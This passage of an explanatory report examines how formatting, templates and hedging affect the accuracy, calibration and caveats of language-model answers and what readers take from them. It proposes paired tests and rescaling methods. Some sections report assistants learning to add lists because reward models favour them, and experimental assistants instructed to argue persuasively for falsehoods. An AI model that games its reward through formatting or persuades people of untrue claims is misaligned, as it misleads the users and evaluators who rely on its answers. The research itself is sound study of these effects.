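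One NASA database fits the criticism of templates even more closely. It included foam strikes only if NASA had declared them "in-flight anomalies", so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how often foam hit the shuttle.

The case shows that people can lose a warning while filling in the proper forms. It can't show how much the layout contributed, because the information was also shortened, passed through several levels of management and judged under pressure to launch on schedule.

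### Why models reach for lists

Chat assistants often use headings and bullets without being asked. Training on human ratings is one likely reason, as it is for confident wording.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined which answers people and models preferred. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the preferred answers contained more bold type and lists. They were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, so users may have been choosing better content rather than the formatting.

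To rule this out for models, the researchers copied answers that contained a list or bold type and removed that formatting from the copies. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the list 76% of the time and the version with bold type 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Six smaller preference models, most built to score answers during training, chose the version with the list between 50% and 94% of the time.

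Very little data was enough to create such a preference. The researchers trained a reward model on about 71,600 pairs of answers, after removing every example that contained a list. This model had almost no preference for lists (51%). Adding about 100 biased pairs (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. An assistant trained with these reward models then used more lists and bold type than before, even with the reward model that had no added pairs, which still had a mild preference for bold type.

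These models are old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. During training, an assistant can add bullets more easily than it can improve an answer's content, so it will learn to add bullets if they raise its score.

Layout may affect people's judgments of answers much less than it affects those of judge models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type. Two people, one of them Soumik, then chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs.

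| Who chose | Chose the markdown version |
|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

Only two people judged the pairs. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing at random. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 percentage points, so the true rate at which people choose markdown could be as high as 70%. That would still be well below the rates for the two Gemini models and Claude, but close to Llama's. The tests also date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released newer judge models.

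On a larger set of pairs, the judges' preference depended on the subject. Most judges strongly preferred markdown for mathematics and factual questions, but the preference was much weaker for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Some of the preference for markdown could be reasonable, because headings and lists may make technical answers easier to use.

These findings show that training can favour lists for reasons unrelated to whether they suit the answer, but they don't show that lists lose caveats. A tester therefore shouldn't ask a judge model which of two layouts is better, because the judge may simply prefer the markdown.

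### What a format request does to accuracy

Asking for a format can change the answer itself. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured this on ten models, using problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, LaTeX or markdown. The templates were simple; the markdown one had a heading for the reasoning and another for the answer. The table shows average accuracy over the three subjects and the average change when the prompt asked for a format.

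| Model | Accuracy with no format | Change with a format (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 |

All six open-weight models, the first six in the table, became less accurate. So did GPT-5 nano, an older closed model, but the three newer closed models didn't. The open models' accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points with markdown and 5.1 with JSON, although the formats ranked differently across models and subjects.

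Lee and colleagues found that merely asking for a format lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Software can also enforce the format by blocking every token that would break it. This blocking, which many researchers had blamed for the loss of accuracy, lowered it by only another 1.6 points. But when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, the model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 89% to about 30%. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

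The models regained most of the lost accuracy when they could reason before using the format. In one version, the model answered freely and a second call put the answer into the template. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. In another version, the model wrote hidden reasoning before its formatted answer, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

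The two-call method could have the opposite effect on caveats. In mathematics, the second call only has to copy a number or a letter to preserve a correct answer. An answer about the law also has conditions, which the second call may drop when it restates the answer. Lee and colleagues scored accuracy and writing quality, so their results don't show how many caveats the second call kept.

Imposing a structure sometimes helped. When Nemotron chose its own layout for logic puzzles, it often began with a table that it filled in before working through the clues, and the early mistakes led to others. The JSON template had a field for reasoning, which made the model work through the clues first.

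### The dispute over the cause

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format is harmful only when a model is already near the limit of its ability. A long set of formatting instructions could also confuse a model, so Fan added a control: a prose prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON prompt, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step. These are the results on 100 hard mathematics problems:

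| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and JSON lowered it by another 28. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its JSON answers hit the length limit and broke off. The limit doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, which was just as large when the model had four times the space and finished every answer.

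Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing with Lee and colleagues' template and 36 points with Fan's. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because without a format Haiku did about as well on Fan's problems (88.7%) as on Lee and colleagues' mathematics problems (91.8%). The templates differed more, since Lee and colleagues asked for only the reasoning and the answer, while Fan's template had more fields. The number of fields also mattered within Fan's study. GPT-4o-mini got 60% right in prose, 51% when it could use any valid JSON, and 34% with the full set of fields. When it had to submit its answer directly to a tool, it wrote out no reasoning first and got 10%.

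Fan also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics when it had to use JSON. This net loss of 7 problems out of 133 is modest evidence that format still affects strong closed models on problems they find difficult. However, Fan cites work by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Both explanations predict that a template does the most harm when it leaves the model no room to reason, and that letting the model reason first should help. They differ on whether newer models have overcome the problem or still have it but show it only on harder questions. A tester should therefore include questions that the model often gets wrong, because easy questions could make any template look harmless.

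### Confidence when accuracy falls

If a template lowers accuracy and the model's confidence stays the same, the model becomes more overconfident. Aggarwal (2026) describes what looks like such a case in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*. Aggarwal trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions about unpredictable events and still answer questions it could work out.

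When the prompt left room for reasoning, the model stated about 90% confidence in its answers to the second kind of question and got 95.8% right, so it was slightly underconfident. When it had to put its answer inside a rigid pair of tags, it wrote no reasoning. Over 409 answers in that format, its stated confidence averaged 84.0% and its accuracy was 57.2%, which made it overconfident by 27 points.

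The special training makes the confidence figure hard to interpret. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no", so the model had little training in stating anything in between. The two formats also used different questions, which may explain some of the fall in accuracy. The result is a good reason to check calibration separately in each template, but it doesn't show that answer tags make ordinary models overconfident.

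### One answer crowding out the others

Many questions have several good answers, and a format can affect which one a model gives. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models for one-word answers to 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree." The models answered in plain text or in JSON with one field.

The largest reported change was on the prompt "Pick a word." The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The effect over all 31 prompts was smaller. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers, and the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the more common answers.

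The effect seems to depend on the specific format rather than on structure in general. XML had about the same effect as JSON, but YAML and CSV, two other data formats, had no significant effect overall. Asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh suggests that much of the difference comes from training models to use tools, which often involves JSON and XML.

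This is related to flattening but differs from it, because a model that answers "oak" hasn't misled anyone about trees. To show flattening, a tester would have to ask ambiguous questions and find that fewer legitimate readings appear in the JSON answers.

The result does affect one method of finding contested cases, which is to look for disagreement between models. Different models agreed more often in JSON than in plain text on the same questions. A single model asked repeatedly was only slightly more repetitive in JSON, so agreement among its own samples should be less affected. A tester who compares models should collect all the answers in the same format, preferably plain text.

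### A paired test

None of the experiments on format requests counted caveats. A paired test can count them by giving the same model the same questions and requesting the answers in different layouts. The test has two parts because a template could change what the model writes or remove qualifiers from an answer that already has them.

In the first part, the model writes directly in each layout:

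1. Choose questions whose answers need conditions, exceptions or more than one reading, and add some simple questions as controls. List the qualifiers and links that a good answer should contain before seeing any output.
2. Ask for each answer in prose, in bullets and in named fields. Request the same content and the same number of words each time, leaving headings and field names out of the count.
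3. Ask for the prose version twice. The difference between the two shows how much variation to expect when the layout stays the same.
4. Check that each answer has the right layout and length.

The test needs the length limit because a tester who lets bullets be shorter than prose will measure mainly the effect of shortening. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often when the length changed most, in either direction. Running the test once without a limit is still worthwhile, because users will see the answers at their natural length.

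Models don't always follow instructions about layout. For the prose version, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, give an instruction that asks for "plain text only" and rules out bold and italic type, lists, markdown and HTML, and they report that models can follow it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, tested ten recent models on instructions that went against the layout each model had used when given no layout instructions. The best model met a single requirement of this kind in every version of the instruction about 80% of the time, and three together about 50% of the time. The benchmark kept the more difficult instructions, so models should follow simple requests more often. The tester should report how many answers broke the rules, because the model may break them most often on the questions that need the most conditions.

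In the second part, the tester has the model convert each prose answer from the first part into bullets and into fields, at the same length. The model also rewrites each answer as new prose, which serves as a control because any retelling can lose a qualifier.

Two people then mark each version without knowing which part of the test it came from. They record whether the main answer changed, and whether each claim kept its qualifier, lost it or was dropped entirely. They should also mark linking words such as "so", "because" and "unless". Removing the bullets and field names beforehand helps to hide the layout, although short fragments may still reveal it.

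Suppose these are the stripping rates, the share of surviving claims that lost a qualifier. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Stripping rate |
|---|---|
| Prose, written directly | 20% |
| Bullets, written directly | 35% |
| Fixed prose, rewritten as prose | 24% |
| Fixed prose, converted to bullets | 26% |

Answers written directly in bullets score 15 points lower than answers written in prose. Converting finished prose to bullets lowers the score by only 2 points more than rewriting it as prose does. In this case the model mostly leaves the conditions out while composing its answer, so a developer could avoid much of the loss by having it write prose first. If the last figure were 39%, writing prose first would not help, because the conversion would remove the conditions.

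The tester should compare results question by question. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the bulleted answer loses a condition that the prose answer keeps on 20, and the reverse happens on 8. The other 72 show no difference and are left out of the calculation. If layout had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A test with only 10 or 20 questions is therefore unlikely to detect an effect unless it is very large.

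### What would count against the charge

If bullets and fields kept as many qualifiers and links between claims as prose of the same length, the claim that templates remove them would be wrong for the model and layouts tested. If bullets kept fewer only when they were shorter than the prose, the cause would be the word limit. A word limit may also explain the losses in the repeatedly retold texts that acquired numbered lists.

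If converting an answer to a template lost no more than rewriting it as prose, that would show that retelling caused the loss. If only small or older models showed losses, that would suggest that the problem is disappearing, as it may be given the accuracy results for newer closed models. But a tester would need to try hard questions before concluding this.

A template with a column for conditions might keep more conditions than prose does, because it prompts the model to supply one for every rule. That would refute the claim that templates are harmful in general, but not the narrower claim that a template loses whatever it has no place for, which the yes-or-no field already supports. To test the narrower claim, the tester can add a "depends on" field to an existing template and keep everything else the same, including the total length. If the missing conditions return, the old template was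 leaving them out. If the field stays empty or contains something vague like "various factors", the model probably didn't know the conditions or didn't recognize that they mattered, and a different layout won't supply them.

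## Testing what readers take away

Keeping a condition in an answer helps only if readers notice it and apply it to their own case. A flat "Yes" may do no harm if the reader looks up the law anyway. Testers can't learn how readers use an answer by counting caveats, so they also have to find out what people believe and do after reading.

### The gap between belief and accuracy

For a set of answers,

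reader gap = average probability readers give that the answers are right − share that are right

If readers give 100 answers an average 85% chance of being right, and 70 are right, the gap is 15 points. This gap is mean overconfidence, calculated from the readers' probabilities instead of the model's confidence, so the tester should again report an AUROC with it, calculated from the same probabilities.

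*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. It reports a calibration gap (how much worse calibrated people are than the model) and a discrimination gap (how much lower their AUROC is). In one analysis, the researchers selected explanations whose type matched the model's confidence in its answer. Compared with the models' ordinary explanations, these narrowed both gaps for all three models, although people generally remained worse calibrated than the models. Part of the readers' error therefore came from wording that did not convey useful information about confidence. The researchers selected the explanations from results they had already collected, so a live system that chose its wording this way might do better or worse.

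### What to ask readers

Experiments on readers use several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | What the tester asks or records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | "How trustworthy is this answer?" | No rating is the right one, so it can't show whether trust is too high |
| Stated belief | "How likely is it that you may legally record this call?" | Readers may not act on the number they give |
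| Reliance | Whether the reader follows the answer or checks it first | Readers may have reached the same decision without the answer |
| Recall of caveats | "What does the answer depend on?", with the answer hidden | Readers can remember a condition and fail to apply it |

Only readers' stated beliefs measure the reader gap directly. Self-reports of behaviour are a poor substitute for records of it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants said their answers drew on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources.

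### How hedges affect decisions

That study mainly tested hedges. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and a fourth group had no AI. Of the three groups with AI, the first saw no hedges, the second saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

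| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

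First-person hedges made people more accurate but didn't change how trustworthy they considered the system. A tester who had asked only about trustworthiness would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

This study gives only weak evidence that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't, although that is the usual summary of it. The two kinds didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Impersonal hedges also had the clearer effect on the answers that contained them, reducing agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. With first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be due to chance.

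First-person hedges may instead have made people doubt the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. If first-person hedges do cause this general doubt, impersonal hedges would be better for an assistant that hedges in the right places, because readers would doubt only the hedged answers. This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

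The benefit of hedging also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so right answers were hedged as often as wrong ones. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. Taken at face value, these figures mean that random impersonal hedging helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 26%. Most assistants are wrong less often than that on everyday questions, so their hedges have to fall mainly on wrong answers to be useful.

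These effects look tiny beside those in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where the opening words of an answer moved reliance from almost none to almost total. Much of the difference comes from how the studies measured reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people chose between relying on an answer and checking it. Kim and colleagues counted whether people's final answer matched the AI's, which includes anyone who checked and came to the same conclusion. Even people without AI matched its answers 58% of the time.

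### How wording affects belief

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured belief directly. The researchers asked 304 Americans to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, using a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100. Each person then read an AI response and moved the slider again. The responses varied in confidence and detail.

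The study separates a *belief switch*, in which a reader crosses the midpoint, from a *belief shift*, which is how far the reader moves towards the AI's position:

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Here a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. If the AI supports a claim, a reader who goes from 40 to 70 has a shift of 30 and has switched sides. A reader who goes from 70 to 90 has a shift of 20 but hasn't switched sides, so a test that recorded only yes-or-no decisions would miss the change.

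The average shift was 10.6 points for low-confidence responses, 15.6 for medium and 13.2 for high. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, high-confidence ones contained boosters such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. "Medium" therefore describes the flat style in which assistants usually write, not moderate hedging. Adding hedges to that style reduced its influence by 5 points. The paper compares plain and boosted responses with hedged ones but not with each other, so it is less certain that plain wording has more influence than boosters.

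Detailed responses, with at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, moved beliefs by an estimated 3.7 points more than responses with one citation and one fact. Detailed, medium-confidence responses changed beliefs most, but the combination had no significant effect beyond the separate effects of detail and confidence.

More influence helped with the factual claims because the AI was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore can't show how far plain wording or extra detail would mislead readers when the AI is wrong.

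Readers also misunderstood which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, with similar rates at all three confidence levels. About 19% of beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position, but only 12% moved away from the position the reader thought it had taken, so some apparent resistance to the AI was misreading. A tester should ask readers what they understood the answer to be, as well as whether they believe it.

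### Links and highlights

The largest of these experiments, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), measured trust. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults rated answers from Google's AI search to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some people saw the answers with links to sources, some with coloured highlights, and others as plain text. Trust was the average of five ratings from 1 to 7, for how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed.

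Links raised trust by 0.09 points and highlights lowered it by 0.16. Both effects are small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was typically more than a point. Trust was no lower when one of an answer's links was broken or led to an irrelevant page. This supports the worry that links reassure people who don't check them, but each altered answer had only one bad link, and readers might have more easily spotted an answer whose sources were all invented.

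Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it marks high or low certainty. Their design doesn't support the claim about high certainty, because no answers highlighted only well-supported statements. Some answers highlighted well-supported statements in green and doubtful ones in orange, and others had only the orange highlights. The orange-only answers scored 0.34 points lower than those with both colours. If readers saw about half their answers in each version, nearly all the loss of trust came from the orange-only answers, though the paper reports a loss for both.

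The researchers added the colours by hand, using orange for claims that conflicted with other evidence online, so the colours didn't show the model's confidence either. Readers who trusted answers with orange highlights less may have been right to do so. A trust rating has no correct value, so the study can't show whether the highlights made readers' beliefs more or less accurate.

Highlights also seem to make people less careful, since readers who saw them spent about 5 seconds less on each answer than those who saw plain text. In the medical study, people took longer when an answer had an impersonal hedge (2.23 minutes against 1.84). The results may differ because the medical readers had to answer a question, so doubt gave them a reason to search, whereas Li and Aral's readers only had to rate the text and could respond to a warning by moving on.

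### Whether readers learn to doubt a bad assistant

People might correct for an overconfident assistant after using it for a while. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the advisers were AI models. On the first four questions discussed, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer.

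The table shows how many readers adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. This was a question the reader had been unsure about in experiments 1 and 2, and one the reader had answered correctly with great confidence in experiment 3.

| Experiment | Readers learned the right answer after each question | Helpful assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
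| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned to discount an assistant that kept making mistakes. The assistant's record made no significant difference when people received no feedback, including in the last row, where the unhelpful assistant appears to have done better.

Readers without feedback still noticed some errors. On the first four questions of experiment 3, assistants persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth, compared with 48% when arguing for a falsehood. People resisted some false claims about things they felt sure of, but didn't become more suspicious of the assistant's next answer.

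Ratings again differed from behaviour. In experiment 2, people rated the unhelpful assistant as more often wrong than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both almost equally. A survey alone would have suggested that they had learned to be careful.

In Experiment 1, readers' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Zero on the confidence scale means complete uncertainty between the two options, so these confidence figures correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 88%. By that conversion, readers were overconfident in their own answers by about 10 percentage points before the conversation and 41 after it.

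These three experiments are close to a worst case. The researchers told the assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to state falsehoods, and most of the readers were psychology students. An ordinary assistant is right far more often and isn't given these instructions. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because someone who illegally records a call in Nevada may never find out. A tester who reveals the right answers between questions will probably make readers look more careful than they are in ordinary use.

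### The untested effect of layout

None of these experiments compared the same answer in prose and in bullets, headings or a table. Li and Aral's study came closest. One group saw the AI text in the format of an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written it. That group's trust was 0.04 points higher, but the difference disappeared in a stricter statistical check. The format and the authorship label also changed together, and both versions were short paragraphs.

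Reformatting an answer could help readers understand it or mislead them. Headings and tables may help readers find the rule for their case. A reader in Nevada who sees a row labelled "Nevada" doesn't have to work out whether "some states" includes hers. But a list can look complete when it isn't, and a reader who stops at the first bullet will miss an exception in the fourth. The effect may depend on whether readers have a specific question or only want a general idea.

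People may like a layout that they understand less well, so annotators' preference for markdown can't show how formatting affects what readers take away. The responses of readers who saw AI-retold texts can't show this either, because retelling changed the content and length of those texts as well as their form.

Comparisons of prose and bulleted answers need to account for length. If the prose version is longer, it may persuade more people simply because it contains more supporting material. Wu and colleagues found that detail changed people's beliefs, and in Jones and colleagues' third experiment a conversation persuaded 42% of readers, while a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17%.

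### An experiment on caveats and layout

A two-by-two experiment could separate the effect of losing a caveat from that of using a template. The tester writes four versions of each answer. Here is a miniature example in which every version has 22 words:

| | Prose | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat kept | Under US federal law, one person's consent is enough to record a call, but some states, such as Nevada, require everyone's consent. | • Federal law: one person's consent is enough to record a call • Some states, such as Nevada: everyone on the call must consent |
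| Caveat dropped | Under US federal law, one person's consent is enough to record a call, and that person can be whoever makes the recording. | • Federal law: one person's consent is enough to record a call • Who can consent: anyone on the call, including whoever records it |

The versions without the caveat have another true statement in its place so that they aren't shorter. Answers in a real test should be longer and have several conditions, because few people will overlook one of only two bullets.

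Each reader sees one randomly chosen version and follows these steps:

1. Read a short scenario, such as "You and a friend are both in Nevada. You want to record your call without telling her."
2. Read the answer.
3. State the probability, from 0 to 100, that recording the call is legal.
4. Choose whether to record, not to record or to look up the law first.
5. With the answer hidden, name the conditions that it depends on.

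The question about conditions comes last because asking it earlier would prompt readers to think about conditions before stating a belief. The tester also needs scenarios in which the caveat makes no difference, such as a call between two people in Virginia. Without these, a version of the answer that made readers doubt everything would look best.

Suppose readers in the Nevada scenario give these average probabilities that recording is legal. The numbers are invented, and the correct probability is close to 0.

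| | Prose | Bullets | Effect of bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat kept | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Caveat dropped | 70% | 72% | +2 points |

Dropping the caveat does the most harm in either layout. But bullets also make beliefs 12 points less accurate when the caveat is kept, so readers get less from it. The effect of bullets with the caveat differs by 10 points from their effect without it, a difference called the interaction. A test that only counted caveats would have rated the two versions in the top row as equal. If the 42% were 20%, bullets would have helped readers use the caveat, and the criticism of templates would be wrong for this kind of answer.

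The answers to the last question help explain such a result. If fewer readers of the bullets can name Nevada's rule, they probably missed it. If just as many can name it but still think recording is legal, they noticed the rule but failed to apply it.

### How many readers the test needs

For a comparison of two groups, the number of readers in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

SD is the standard deviation of readers' probabilities, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 5,

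n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392

Five points is a reasonable target because hedges made about that much difference in Wu and colleagues' study. With 100 readers per group, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The standard deviation of 25 is an assumption that the tester should check in a small pilot. If it is 35, each group needs about 768 readers.

The total for the two-by-two design depends on the question. These figures are for an effect of 5 points:

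| Question | Readers per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do bullets change beliefs on average, with and without the caveat? | 196 | 784 |
| Do bullets change beliefs when the caveat is kept? | 392 | 1,568 |
| Does the effect of bullets differ depending on whether the caveat is kept? | 784 | 3,136 |

The first question needs the fewest readers because it pools the two prose groups together and the two bullet groups together. The last question needs the most because it compares two differences, each of which is uncertain.

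About 392 readers per version are also enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who can name the condition. The tester will have to recruit more than that because some people won't pay attention. Kim and colleagues excluded 38% of their responses, and at that rate the tester would need about 636 recruits per version to get 392 usable readers.

Asking each reader about several subjects reduces the number of readers needed. If a reader's errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.3, asking eight questions each would reduce the number from 392 to about 152. But readers who meet several hidden exceptions may start looking for them, so most of the questions should not contain one. A small set of questions also limits how widely the result applies, however many readers take part. For example, a result from eight legal questions may not hold for medical ones.

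## Correcting overconfident and flattened answers

A developer has to know which fault a test has found before choosing a remedy, because fixing one fault can leave another in place. Lowering a stated confidence from 95% to 70% doesn't add Nevada's rule to an answer, and a model trained to hedge won't necessarily hedge on the answers it gets wrong. Badly calibrated numbers are the easiest fault to correct.

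### Rescaling confidence

A developer can improve a model's confidence values without changing the model. This requires a set of questions with known answers, separate from those used to test the result.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the best-known method, temperature scaling, for programs that classify images and documents. It divides the raw score z of each possible answer by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

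probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a very large T makes them nearly equal, but T never changes which answer has the highest probability. The developer chooses the T that gives the best log score on the held-out questions. Temperature scaling reduced one image classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. This temperature is separate from the setting that controls randomness when a model writes.

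A stated percentage c needs one more step, because it has no raw scores. The developer converts it to log-odds, divides by T and converts it back:

new confidence = σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With T = 2, 95% becomes 81%, 80% becomes 67% and 60% becomes 55%. In the invented set of 20 answers from the explanation of calibration scores, this would reduce mean overconfidence from 13.5 points to 1.7 and the ECE from 0.195 to 0.097. The discrimination score (AUROC) would stay at 0.49, because the answers keep the same order when ranked by confidence.

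Temperature scaling pulls every value towards 50% but can't move one across it. If a model always states more than 50% and gets fewer than half its answers right, no temperature can calibrate it. Platt scaling solves this by adding a shift b, so the new confidence is σ(a × log-odds + b). Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared the two methods on the stated confidence of eleven small open models. These are four of the 22 results:

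| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, school science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, school science | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common misconceptions | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, school science | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

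Platt scaling made Gemma's confidence look almost perfectly calibrated by lowering the average to about 25%, but the new values are still nearly useless for choosing which answers to check. For the largest Qwen model, which was already well calibrated, both methods slightly increased the calibration error.

*Wired for Overconfidence* reports a similar contrast for Llama 3.2 3B on questions about obscure facts, where temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302 and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the two methods worked about equally well.

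Rescaling takes very little computation, but a temperature fitted on one task may not suit another. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the misconceptions, so a developer who used the first temperature for both would have left most of the overconfidence on the misconceptions. Rescaling can also make the values hard to use. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for a set of medical questions was about 48, which compressed stated values of 50% to 100% into a range of about 50% to 62%.

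These corrections don't change the answer's wording, because they happen after the model has written it. An app that rescales a confidence of 95% to 62% can show the new number, but the text beside it will still be an unqualified "Yes".

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can change the numbers the model itself produces. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual right-or-wrong reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

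reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the model's true chance of being right, and negative otherwise, so the model maximises its expected reward by reporting p. With p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When the model reports p, its expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours accuracy as well as calibration.

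The correctness term is necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest model with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.24, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier term also can't be weighted too heavily. If it counted double, the same honest model would average 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, so a deliberate error would again score higher. Replacing the Brier term with the log score can cause the same problem, because its penalties have no limit.

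Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 92 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | – |
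| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 249 |
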